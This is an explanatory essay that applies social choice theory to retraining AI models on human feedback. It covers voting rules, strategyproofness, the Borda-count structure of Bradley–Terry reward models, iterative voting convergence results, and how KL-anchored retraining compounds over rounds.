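# What repeated elections and iterated voting teach about retraining AI on people's preferences

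## What is repeated when an AI system is retrained on people's feedback?

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on people's judgments, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The company combines many people's marks into a single training signal and adjusts the model to produce more of what people preferred. It then repeats the process with new judgments on the new model's answers.

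People disagree about what makes an answer good, so training an AI system on their feedback means combining conflicting opinions into one. Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions mathematically, have worked on that problem since the eighteenth century, mostly for elections. They have also studied repetition, as when committee members change their votes after a straw poll, electorates settle one issue after another, or politicians seek re-election. How much of this work applies to AI depends first on what counts as a single vote in AI training, and then on what repeats in each case.

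### One set of ballots, three winners

A ballot is whatever a voter hands in, such as one name or a ranking of all the candidates. The ballots of all the voters together form a profile, and a voting rule is a procedure that turns the profile into one collective result. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* shows how much hangs on the rule. Twenty-one voters rank four candidates:

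| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Under plurality, only first choices count, and A wins with 8 votes against 7 for B and 6 for C, even though 13 of the 21 voters put A last. The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With four candidates, a first place earns three points, a second place two, a third place one and a last place none. B wins with 44 points, ahead of C (38), A (24) and D (20). A candidate's Borda score is also the total number of votes it would get in separate two-way contests against each rival, a description that comes up again in AI training.

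Pairwise majority uses the same two-way contests but counts only who wins each one. C beats A by 13 votes to 8, D by 14 to 7, and B by 11 to 10. Voting theorists call a candidate who beats every other a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and opponent. So three sensible rules elect three different candidates from the same preferences. One can argue for B because it loses to C by only one vote and all 21 voters prefer it to D, or for C because a majority prefers it to B. Theorists have never agreed on which argument should prevail.

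On an approval ballot, voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins. If all 21 voters approve their top two, B wins with 16 marks. Suppose no one's ranking changes, but the seven voters who rank the candidates B, D, C, A now find C acceptable too. C then wins with 18 marks to B's 16.

A Condorcet winner need not exist. *Voting Rules*, lecture notes by Procaccia and Singh (2026), gives an example in which one voter ranks a, b, c, another ranks c, a, b, and a third ranks b, c, a. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The group's preferences form a majority cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Any rule that must name a winner has to override at least one of these majorities, and rules differ in which they override. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*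 (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such a cycle with 23 voters. The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, elects A. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, elects B.

### No rule makes honesty always safe

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a theorem about rules that accept any ranking from each voter, pick exactly one winner without using chance, and have at least three candidates who can win. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the possible winners.

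Another small example from Procaccia and Singh's notes uses the Borda count. Two voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d and a third ranks them b, c, d, a, so b wins with 7 points to 6 for a. One of the first two voters can make a win by falsely submitting a, c, d, b. This puts b, the strongest rival, below candidates the voter likes less and lowers its score to 5.

Relaxing any one of the theorem's conditions can make a strategyproof rule possible. With only two candidates, majority voting is strategyproof. Another option is random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and follows it. Nobody gains by lying, because their ballot may be the one that decides the result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that this also works for AI models, provided that each person's satisfaction is a weighted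 sum of known features of the model's behaviour. Deciding query by query, with each person voting only on the direction, works too. A rule can also be strategyproof if voters' possible preferences are restricted. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate an AI output at 3, 6 and 6. If the rule averages the ratings, the first person can report 0 and pull the result from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 they think it deserves. Using the median prevents this, because the result is 6 whether they report 3 or 0.

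### One retraining round, step by step

A retraining round begins with the current model. Engineers give it a set of prompts and sample two or more outputs for each. They want outputs from the model being trained, or from a closely related one, because models phrase things differently and comparisons of an unrelated model's outputs are less useful for correcting this one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this as an important working assumption of the field but concedes that little public documentation of it exists.

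Feedback givers then compare the outputs. Some are paid annotators who follow long written instructions. Others are ordinary users who pick the better of two answers in a chat application, though companies do not always train on those choices. The form may offer five grades, from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, or eight grades and no tie, but training often uses only which answer won. A thumbs-up button is closer to an approval ballot. Purchased data tends to arrive in weekly batches. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting six weeks, with the buyer hoping to see improvement by the fourth or fifth week, and mentions that data for Meta's Llama 2 was collected in 14 stages. Several cycles of feedback can therefore pass before a company releases a new model.

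The third step fits a reward model, a learned function r that scores outputs so as to predict which ones people prefer. The usual form comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It ties the chance that a person prefers output y to output z to the gap between their scores:

P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two outputs with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen, while the higher-scored output has a 73 percent chance if the gap is 1 and an 88 percent chance if it is 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))) over all the comparisons. In practice a neural network computes r from the text, so it can also score outputs that nobody has compared.

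Last comes the model itself. Training shifts it towards outputs with high scores, but the scores are only an estimate, and a model that chases them without limit can end up far from anything people would like. Developers therefore penalise departure from a reference model, the anchor. Write π(y) for the probability that the new model gives to output y, and base(y) for the anchor's probability. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard objective, which is to choose π so as to maximise

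(average of r(y) under π) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ base)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/base(y)) over the new model's outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. A larger β weakens the penalty on this divergence, so training pushes the new model further from the base model.

If training could set every probability freely, the solution would have a simple form. At the best π, moving a little probability from one output to another brings no gain, so the quantity r(y) − (1/β) · log(π(y)/base(y)) must be the same for every output. Solving for π gives

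π*(y) ∝ base(y) · exp(β r(y))

The new model's probability for each output is the anchor's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the output's score, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. If the anchor gives an output zero probability, so does the new model, whatever the output's score. Developers may keep the same anchor for every round or replace it with the latest model each time. If they replace it, the factors from successive rounds multiply.

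This is a simplified picture of modern training. Lambert lists three main methods used after a model's initial training: imitation of written examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert credits preference training mostly with improving style and capturing subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. AI systems also supply some of the comparisons, but the leading companies do not publish what share. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model. This changes the engineering, but as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the reward is still there implicitly, and so is the question of whose preferences count.

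### The Borda count inside the reward model

The third of these steps implicitly applies a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when people with different preferences supply the comparisons and the data do not record who made which choice, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by their Borda scores. An output's Borda score here is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. The proof assumes unlimited data, uniformly drawn pairs, and a model that can give each output any score.

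The idea of the proof is short. At the best fit, nudging the score of any single output up or down brings no improvement. Working out that condition for an output y gives

Borda(y) = average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

In words, the win rate that the model predicts for y must equal its actual win rate. Replacing r(y) with a variable t turns the right-hand side into a function that is the same for every output and always rises with t. An output with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher r, and vice versa. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

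The 21 voters from before can stand in for people giving feedback, with A, B, C and D as four possible outputs for one prompt. Fitting the model to all their pairwise preferences gives scores of about 0.65 for B, 0.33 for C, −0.39 for A and −0.60 for D, which is the Borda order. The fit also predicts that people choose C over B 42 percent of the time, but 52 percent of the voters prefer C. With a single score per output, the model cannot rank B above C for doing better overall and also predict that C narrowly beats B head-to-head.

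The policy step then turns scores into behaviour. Suppose the anchor produces the four outputs equally often. With β at 1, the new model produces B 42 percent of the time, C 31, A 15 and D 12. With β at 5, it produces B 83 percent of the time, C 17, and A and D together less than 1. The voters and the reward model are the same in both cases, so the engineer's choice of β determines how much of the losing side's preference remains in the model's behaviour.

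Halpern and colleagues note that a Borda count favours the compromise that no group strongly objects to, and they repeat the classic complaint that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones. An answer that is broadly acceptable to the people who gave feedback can still be bad for someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Low-income students lose information they badly need for a slight gain to the majority, because comparisons record which answer a person preferred but not how much it mattered to them.

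The reward model does not show majority cycles. In the three-voter cycle, each option wins half of its comparisons, so the fitted reward model gives all three the same score, and training leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the anchor. A developer who looked only at the reward model could not tell this cycle from a population that is indifferent among the options.

### Where the equivalence fails

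Real training meets none of the proof's assumptions exactly. Uneven sampling is the mildest departure. If the outputs in each pair come from a non-uniform distribution, the version of the theorem that Halpern and colleagues prove still holds, but the Borda score then measures an output's success against other outputs drawn from that distribution. The score therefore depends mostly on how an output does against common outputs. For the same reason, near-duplicates among the candidates can change the result.

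Limited data is a more ordinary problem. Each feedback giver sees a tiny share of the possible outputs, so the reward model has to estimate the rest. It must do this by tying each output's score to the scores of others that share its features, and this is where the voting guarantees fail. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that compute a score as a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that the Bradley–Terry fit, along with a wide family of similar methods, can violate unanimity, meaning that the fitted scores can rank one output above another even when everyone prefers the second.

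Their construction uses three outputs, a, b and c, and a close copy of each. Voters disagree about the main ordering, but a majority likes a best, so the fit puts a positive weight on the feature in which a is strongest. Each copy has slightly less of that feature than its original. Every voter prefers the copy of c to c, but large disagreements dominate the fit, so this small unanimous comparison has little influence and the copy scores lower than c. A Borda count on the same ballots would always rank the copy above c. The result shows that this failure can happen, but not how often anything similar happens in deployed reward models, which typically train their features as well as the weights. Halpern and colleagues report that later work has extended the failure to richer kinds of reward model, so linearity alone does not explain it.

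Preprocessing can also change the voting rule, even if the engineer regards it as data cleaning. Many developers collect several opinions on each pair of outputs and keep only the majority's choice, because they assume the minority is noise. A model fitted to those labels ranks outputs by how many pairwise contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. For the 21 voters, this makes C the winner instead of B.

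### How far the comparison with voting goes

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares elections with RLHF. An election has a fixed, finite list of candidates, and voting theory usually assumes that each voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the possible outputs are endless, the people giving feedback may not represent the users, and there is no guarantee about who compares which outputs. An election selects one or a few winners, while a reward model must score every possible output, including those that did not exist when people gave feedback. This is like using this year's ballots to rate next year's candidates. Dai and Fleisig conclude that combining opinions and generalising from them are separate problems, and that the field has worked almost exclusively on the second.

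They also consider which classical requirements on voting rules carry over. Unanimity and Condorcet consistency, the requirement that a rule elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, do so once restated for scores and unseen outputs. A ban on ties has no clear counterpart. They consider strategyproofness less pressing because there are so many alternatives and the result is a scoring function. They seem right that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not literally apply, since a reward model names no single winner, but they seem to underestimate the problem of strategic voting. Burying a rival works directly on Borda scores, and Siththaranjan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the Borda result, that annotators can have a reason to misreport.

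Conitzer and colleagues are more concerned with choices that developers make without noticing, such as who gives feedback and what criteria they use. Past projects have recruited people from online labour markets such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Conitzer and colleagues propose making the voting rule explicit by having a small jury rank the same set of outputs, combining the rankings with a rule that the developer has chosen and can defend, and training on the result. They also raise the possibility, which most elections exclude, of building several systems for groups that want different things instead of looking for one answer.

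Unlike voters, who answer to nobody, paid annotators work under instructions. This further difference gets little attention in either paper. Lambert lists as open questions whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values, and whether the repetitive work changes their preferences. Part of what the reward model learns may be the company's opinion, passed on through the annotators.

### Four kinds of repetition

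Voting theorists use "repeated voting" to mean several things, three of which are described here, and retraining an AI system on people's feedback is a fourth kind of repetition. Results about one kind do not automatically apply to another. In iterative voting, there is a single decision, and voters who see the current tally may change their ballots before the result is final. The main question is whether they eventually stop changing them. In temporal voting, the same voters make a series of separate decisions, as when a town council works through its budget year by year. In a re-election, voters judge an officeholder's record.

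| | Who votes | What voters see | Where the options come from | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revising ballots on one decision | The same people throughout | The current tally or the current winner | A fixed list | Everyone's latest ballot; only the last tally takes effect |
| Deciding a sequence of issues | The same people, or nearly | Earlier results | A new list for each issue, usually set from outside | Past decisions stand, and so does the record of who won and lost |
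| Re-electing or replacing an incumbent | A broadly stable electorate | The incumbent's record in office | The incumbent and any challengers | The incumbent's position and reputation |
| Retraining a model | Whichever annotators and users give feedback that round | A few outputs at a time, and no tally | Outputs of the latest model | The model, sometimes the anchor, and often old comparisons |

Retraining has something in common with every other row of the table but matches none of them. As with a council's decisions, each round takes effect and people live with the result. But a council knows which members lost last time and could make it up to them, while pooled feedback usually carries no names. The anchor resembles an incumbent's advantage because the old probabilities multiply the new ones, but the usual alternative to the present model is a retrained version of itself rather than an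 outside challenger. As in iterative voting, people react to what the last round produced, but here that is a model already in use, and they never see the feedback totals.

The deepest difference is in the options column, as the example with 21 voters shows. After the first round with β at 5, the model produces almost only B and C. Suppose the developer then collects new comparisons among this model's outputs and fits a new reward model under the ideal conditions of the Borda theorem. B led the first round because it beat D 21–0, but the model now rarely produces D. C wins about 52 percent of its new comparisons and B just under 50, so the second reward model ranks C first. The voters reported honestly and held the same opinions in both rounds. The winner changed because the first round of training changed which outputs were compared in the second.

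## Do voters who keep revising their ballots reach a stable result?

In the example with 21 voters, the winner changed between rounds because the options changed. In iterative voting, the candidates and the voters' opinions stay fixed, and only the ballots change. Four computer scientists proposed the model in 2010, with online scheduling polls and small committees in mind. They later developed it more fully in *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2016).

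In iterative voting, everyone casts a ballot and sees the tally. Voters may then change their ballots one at a time, with the tally updated after each change, and a voter makes a change only if it produces a winner they like better. The process stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no voter can gain by changing their ballot. A voter's best response is the ballot that gives them the best result, given how the others are currently voting. The model assumes that voters are short-sighted. They know the tally but not each other's preferences, and they do not consider what others will do next. Lev and Rosenschein (2016) defend this assumption in *Convergence of Iterative Scoring Rules*, arguing that people are notoriously bad at reasoning backwards from the end of a game.

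### One voter at a time

Suppose eight voters use plurality voting, with ties broken alphabetically. The tally is 3 for a, 3 for b and 2 for c, so a wins. One of c's supporters ranks c first, b second and a third. This voter cannot make c win but can make b win, and so switches to b. The tally becomes 3 for a, 4 for b and 1 for c, so b wins.

What happens next depends on c's other supporter. If that voter ranks c over a over b, they now have a reason to switch to a, which makes the tally 4 to 4, and a wins again on the tie-break. No voter can then get a better result by switching, so the process stops after two moves. If the other supporter also prefers b to a, the process stops after one move and b wins. In both cases, the revisions turn a three-way race into a majority contest between a and b. Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, prove that revisions always have this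 effect when voters start from honest ballots and exactly two candidates are within one vote of winning.

The process must stop because a losing candidate can never win again once a voter deserts it. Let s be the winning score just before such a move, with tie-breaks counted in. After the move, both the old winner and the new one have at least s. The deserted candidate was already behind and has just lost a vote, so one extra vote would still leave it short of s. A single voter can take a vote away from only one of the two leaders, so the deserted candidate still can't beat the other. Later moves preserve this situation because each adds a vote to whichever candidate becomes the new winner. In the example, c falls to one vote after the first move and can no longer win.

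With n voters and m candidates, voters can therefore leave losing candidates at most mn times. A voter may also leave the current winner for a candidate they like better. Each such switch moves them up their own ranking, so they can make at most m − 1 of these switches in a row. Meir, Polukarov and colleagues combine the two counts into a limit of m²n² moves from any starting point. If everyone starts with an honest ballot, nobody has a reason to leave the winner in this way, and the limit drops to mn. For the eight voters above, the limit is 24 moves, and they needed only two.

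The argument depends on several conditions. Voters must make direct replies, meaning that they switch their vote to the candidate who wins as a result. Meir and colleagues construct a cycle with one fixed vote for a and two active voters. One of the two keeps switching between b and c, neither of which they want, to create a three-way tie that a wins. Those moves are best responses, but they are not direct, and the two voters never stop changing their votes. Votes must also carry equal weight. With three voters whose ballots count once, twice and three times, Meir and colleagues found a cycle that starts from honest ballots and uses only direct best responses.

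Whether voters reach a stable result depends partly on how ties are broken. A fixed order of priority among the candidates, such as alphabetical order, guarantees convergence from any starting point. If a lottery breaks ties, convergence is certain only when voters start with honest ballots and always choose a best response. If the tie-breaking rule can be any function of the set of tied candidates, Lev and Rosenschein show that no voting rule in the large family they studied, including plurality, is guaranteed to converge.

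### Most other rules can cycle

That family is the positional scoring rules, which give each candidate points according to its place on a ballot. It includes plurality, the Borda count and veto. Veto gives a point for every place except the last, so each voter in effect rejects one candidate. With a fixed tie-breaking order, veto converges too. Lev and Rosenschein prove that plurality and veto are the only positional scoring rules that always converge.

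The Borda count can therefore cycle, which matters because a reward model fitted to pooled feedback implicitly ranks outputs by Borda score. A cycle can occur with only two voters and three candidates. Suppose voter 1 ranks the candidates a, b, c and voter 2 ranks them b, c, a. Both start by voting honestly, and alphabetical order breaks ties.

| | Voter 1's ballot | Voter 2's ballot | Points for a, b, c | Winner |
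|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots | a, b, c | b, c, a | 2, 3, 1 | b |
| Voter 1 moves | a, c, b | b, c, a | 2, 2, 2 | a |
| Voter 2 moves | a, c, b | c, b, a | 2, 1, 3 | c |
| Voter 1 moves | a, b, c | c, b, a | 2, 2, 2 | a |
| Voter 2 moves | a, b, c | b, c, a | 2, 3, 1 | b |

The last line repeats the first, so the voters are in a cycle. Voter 1 moves b down the ballot, which moves c up. Voter 2 takes advantage of this, and voter 1 then has to move c down instead. Under plurality, a candidate whom voters have abandoned does not return to contention, but here each attempt to defeat one rival brings the other back. No pair of ballots is stable in this example, because voter 1 can always find a ballot that makes candidate a win, and voter 2 can always find one that prevents it.

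Researchers have found similar cycles for approval voting, the Copeland rule, ranked pairs and several other common methods. Voters do reach a stable result if they follow simpler habits, such as moving their favorite of the k current front-runners to the top of their ballot. Goldberg, Mavronicolas and Wąs (2026) note in *Complexity of (Non-)Convergence in Iterative Voting* that this habit leads to a stable result under every positional scoring rule with a fixed tie-breaking order.

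Yet simulated voters almost always reach a stable result, even under rules that don't guarantee one. Meir and colleagues think a weaker property explains much of this. Under some rules, voters can cycle, but from every state at least one sequence of moves leads to a stable one. They prove this for plurality with ties broken by lottery. Voters who move in random order will eventually follow such a sequence. The two-voter Borda example has no such sequence, though Meir and colleagues suspect that elections with more voters may.

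Ballots can also be stable simply because the winner is a few votes ahead. No single voter can then change the result, so nobody has a reason to revise their ballot. Meir and colleagues concede that with more than a handful of voters, almost every set of ballots is already an equilibrium. A simulation that "converges" may therefore be one in which no voter ever changed a ballot.

### Voters who doubt the poll

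The stability concept itself has a weakness. If three or more voters all vote for the candidate whom everyone ranks last, no single voter can change the outcome, and the result counts as stable. Lev and Rosenschein mention earlier work that found hundreds of thousands of equilibria in games with just ten voters and five candidates. Stability therefore rules out too few results to be of much use as a prediction.

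*A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Meir, Lev and Rosenschein, 2014) instead models voters who do not quite trust the tally. In its running example, a poll of 100 voters shows 45 for *a*, 40 for *b* and 15 for *c*. One of *c*'s supporters prefers *b* to *a*. Under strict best response, this voter has no reason to switch to *b*, because *a* would still win 45 to 41. But the poll might be wrong, and most people would say the sensible vote is for *b*.

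In the model, each voter uses the poll to judge which tallies are possible, without assigning them probabilities. Ballot x locally dominates ballot y if x does at least as well in all of those tallies and better in at least one. Voters abandon a dominated ballot. Suppose the voter in the example thinks each count could be off by five. Then a and b might tie, but c cannot win, so a vote for b dominates a vote for c. Another supporter of c who prefers a to b will switch to a for the same reason. If these voters instead thought the counts could be off by twenty, c might still win, and they could reasonably stay with c.

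Meir, Lev and Rosenschein prove that such voters quickly reach a stable result under plurality if they start by voting honestly. In their simulations, on both generated and real preferences, votes usually became concentrated on two candidates. Political scientists know this pattern in real plurality elections as Duverger's law.

### When everyone revises at once

The voters discussed so far revise their ballots one at a time. Voters who respond to an opinion poll act simultaneously, as do people who give feedback in one retraining round, since many of them judge the same model before it changes. The 2010 paper showed that plurality voting can fail to converge when voters move simultaneously.

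*Trembling toward Duverger* (Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives a small example. Two voters support A, one ranks B, C, A, and one ranks C, B, A, so the tally is 2 for A, 1 for B and 1 for C. The last two voters could each force a tie with A by switching to the other's candidate. If one of them switches first, the tie appears and the other keeps their ballot. If both switch at once, they swap ballots, the tally doesn't change, and they have the same reason to switch again.

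Weigel and colleagues ask how often this happens under plurality. In their model, every voter sees the exact counts in a poll, and then all of them revise their ballots at once. Each voter leaves out their own ballot and imagines that each of the others has a tiny, independent probability p of going to a different candidate by mistake. They choose the ballot with the highest expected value as p approaches zero. In practice, a voter considers the most likely mistakes that would let their vote affect the result. If their favourite is far behind, it would take many mistaken ballots to bring that candidate into contention and only a few to tie the two leaders, so they vote for the leader they prefer.

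The main theorem assumes that voters start with honest ballots. If both leaders are at least four votes ahead of every other candidate, then after one revision every voter backs the leader they prefer, and nobody wants to change their ballot again. The margin is four because each voter leaves out their own ballot, which can shrink a gap by one, and the remaining three votes are just enough to ensure that the stray ballots needed to bring the leaders level cannot also bring a third candidate within one vote of them. With three candidates, it is enough for the runner-up to lead the last candidate by two votes, or by one if the gap between the leaders is even.

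One-step convergence can thus fail only if the runner-up and the third candidate are nearly tied. If each of N voters draws their preferences independently from the same distribution, the probability of failure is at most a constant divided by √N, or O(N^(−1/2)). Making the electorate a hundred times larger cuts this bound to a tenth. If two candidates are clearly more popular than the rest, the probability falls exponentially as N grows.

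Near-ties can lead voters through an odd intermediate result before they settle. In one of the paper's examples, the tally starts at 4 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. C's supporters switch to B. At the same time, B's supporters, who like A almost as much and see C close behind, switch to A. The next tally is 7 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. With C gone, B's original supporters return, and B wins 5 to 4. That result is stable, and B would also have won a straight majority vote against A.

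Other near-ties never settle. Six voters are enough for a cycle in which the lead changes hands:

| Poll | Votes for A, B, C | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 2, 2 | Three-way tie |
| Second | 1, 4, 1 | B |
| Third | 3, 2, 1 | A |
| Fourth | 3, 2, 1 | A |
| Fifth | 2, 2, 2 | Three-way tie, and the cycle repeats |

From the tie, three voters whose second choice is B switch to B, while a B supporter who likes A nearly as much switches to A. When they see B far ahead, A's two supporters go back to voting for A, and a supporter of C also switches to A. The third and fourth polls are identical, but three voters change their ballots between them, so getting the same poll twice doesn't show that opinion has settled. The ballots can still change because a voter who leaves out their own ballot when reading the poll sees different numbers depending on whom they last voted for.

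Weigel and colleagues also prove that cycles can be arbitrarily long with only three candidates. For every odd ℓ ≥ 3, they construct an electorate of 3(ℓ + 4) voters whose poll repeats only after ℓ rounds and whose individual ballots repeat only after 2ℓ. In these long cycles, however, the same candidate leads throughout, so the result is stable even though the ballots keep changing.

Approval voting can fare worse. Kloeckner (2022), in *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting*, studied voters who follow the Leader Rule: approve everyone you prefer to the expected winner, and approve the expected winner too if you prefer them to the runner-up. Voters who follow this sensible rule may never reach a stable result, although any stable result they do reach elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Kloeckner constructed electorates whose results cycle among candidates other than the Condorcet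 winner. If voters also refuse ever to approve their least favourite candidates, the cycle can elect someone whom a majority ranks last.

Kloeckner proves that the cycles persist even when only some voters react to each poll, provided that fraction is large enough. In simulations, cycles were rare with the plain Leader Rule, but with the variant they appeared in more than 15 percent of the generated electorates under some assumptions about preferences. In examples of this kind, a single rigged poll at the start can keep the Condorcet winner from being elected even if all the later polls are accurate, and the outcome can depend on whether the number of polls is odd or even.

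Voters who revise their ballots simultaneously can still reach a stable result. Kloeckner cites a 2015 theorem by Meir showing that, under certain assumptions, plurality voters who are unsure of the tally converge even when any number of them revise at once. A voter who treats nearby tallies as equally possible has less reason to react to a change of one vote.

### Predicting whether a vote will settle

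Goldberg and colleagues show that it is hard in general to tell in advance which electorates will settle and which will cycle. They consider plurality elections in which a group of voters may change their ballots together, as long as every member prefers the new winner and votes for it. A result is stable only if no group can gain by doing this.

Deciding whether an election can reach a stable result from honest ballots within a given number of steps is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed sequence of moves is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every large case. Deciding whether a cycle of a given length exists is also NP-complete, although that proof uses voters of unequal weight and some who never change their ballots.

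Even when a stable result exists, voters may be unable to reach it. In an example with five voters, two rank the candidates a, b, c, and the others rank them b, a, c; c, a, b; and c, b, a. Candidate a beats each rival by three votes to two. The result is stable only if the first four voters listed all vote for a. But the voter who ranks b first will switch to a only to unseat c, and the voter who ranks c, a, b will switch to a only to unseat b. No sequence of moves from honest ballots leads both of them to vote for a and keep doing so.

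These results concern the hardest cases and coordinated groups. When single voters take turns under plurality, the process is known to end, but predicting where it ends can still be hard. Kavner and Xia cite a 2015 proof that deciding whether voters can reach a given equilibrium is NP-complete.

### Is the stable result a good one?

The order of moves alone can decide the winner. Kavner and Xia give an example with nine voters:

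| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, c, b |
| 2 | b, c, a |
| 1 | b, a, c |
| 3 | c, b, a |

Each candidate has three first places, and a wins the tie. If one of c's supporters revises first, they switch to b, and b stays the winner. If a voter who ranks b, c, a revises first, they switch to c, and c wins in the end. Whoever chooses which committee member revises next therefore also decides the result. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, a is worth 7 points to the group, b 9 and c 11, so revision helps either way, but it helps more when c wins.

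In 2013, Simina Brânzei and colleagues proposed measuring the damage that revision can do by comparing the honest winner with the worst winner that voters can reach by revising from honest ballots. They measured a candidate's value to the group by the points the voting rule awards. Plurality does very well on this measure because the final winner has at most one first-place supporter fewer than the honest winner. Under veto, the honest winner's value can exceed the final winner's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of candidates. Under the Borda count with four or more candidates, the factor grows at least in proportion to the number of voters.

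The good result for plurality depends heavily on the measure used, which ignores everything below first place. Kavner and Xia count second and lower choices too. Suppose there are 14 voters, of whom five rank the candidates a, c, b; five rank them b, a, c; one ranks them c, a, b; and three rank them c, b, a. If everyone votes honestly, a and b get five votes each, c gets four, and a wins on the tie-break. Supporters of c then switch to whichever leader they prefer, and b ends up winning by 7 votes to 6. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, the voters' true rankings give a 16 points and b only 13. Revision has replaced a winner whom three of the 14 voters rank last with one whom six rank last.

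The loss grows with the number of voters. Kavner and Xia prove that with n voters and m candidates, the worst-case loss lies between (u₂ − uₘ)(n/m − 2) and n·u₁, where u₁, u₂ and uₘ are the values of a voter's first, second and last choices. With 302 voters, split 101, 101, 49 and 51 among the same four rankings, the loss is 99 points.

If every ranking is equally likely for every voter, the final winner is on average worth more to the group than the candidate who would have won on honest ballots, by an amount that does not shrink as the electorate grows. Revision matters mostly when two candidates are nearly tied, and it then picks the one that a majority prefers. The chance of such a tie falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, but the expected gain when one occurs grows roughly with √n, so the two effects cancel. This is less impressive than the paper's title suggests,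 because a fixed total gain shared among n people is close to nothing for each of them once n is large.

This result does not hold for all electorates either. Real preferences are not uniformly random, so Kavner and Xia (2024), in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, tried another distribution. On average, a share p of voters rank a > b > c, an equal share rank b > c > a, and the rest divide evenly between c > b > a and c > a > b. In large electorates with an even number of voters, revision helps on average if p is between a third and 0.4 and hurts if it is between 0.4 and a half. With an odd number, revision always helps on average. Because adding one voter can reverse the average effect, it is a poor basis for recommending or forbidding revision.

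### What people do in experiments

These results are about hypothetical voters, and there is little laboratory evidence about real ones. Weigel and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Fairstein and colleagues as evidence that people change their votes in response to polls. That supports the models' most basic assumption, but it does not show that people choose best responses or that they eventually stop revising. Meir, Polukarov and colleagues described a 2015 study by Tal, Meir and Gal as only a preliminary step, and hoped that later experiments would sort voters into a few types whose next moves researchers could predict.

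Kavner and Xia judge both the simulations and the experiments with human subjects inconclusive on whether revision leads to better decisions. Cycles, in which the vote swings back and forth, are even more speculative. Weigel and colleagues suggest that repeated polls in a close three-way race might cause them, but leave open whether anyone could observe this in an actual election.

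## Does an AI system retrained round after round reach a stable result?

The convergence theorems for ballot revision don't apply to feedback on an AI model, because the people giving it see no tally, answer simultaneously and judge newly generated options in every round. They could also hardly work out a best response, because they don't know what others chose or how the developer will combine the answers. Even if the theorems' conditions held, best responses are guaranteed to converge only under plurality and veto, not under the Borda count that the reward model implicitly applies.

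Stability also has a different meaning in retraining, where a model is stable if another round of feedback and training would return the same model. A model can be unstable even if everyone answers honestly and never changes their mind, so it helps to start with the effect of repetition alone.

### The same opinions, ten times over

Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B, and in every round 60 percent of people prefer A and 40 percent prefer B. The starting model gives each answer half the time. The Bradley–Terry score gap that reproduces a 60/40 split is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With only two answers, this gap does not depend on how often the model produces each one, so every round yields the same reward model.

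If the anchor stays fixed, every round also poses the same optimisation problem, and the solution is always base(y) · exp(β r(y)). With β at 1, the odds of A over B become 1.5 to 1. The model gives answer A 60 percent of the time after the first round and 60 percent after the tenth. (The match with the vote share is a coincidence of β = 1 and even starting odds. With β at 2, the figure would be 69 percent.)

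If the anchor moves to the latest model each time, the second round starts from odds of 1.5 to 1 and multiplies them by 1.5 again. After T rounds,

π_T(y) ∝ base(y) · exp(T β r(y))

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) derives the same formula for a training method that makes each improved model the next round's reference. In the example, ten rounds bring the odds of answer A to about 58 to 1, so the model gives it 98 percent of the time. Ten cautious rounds with β at 1 have the same effect as one round with β at 10.

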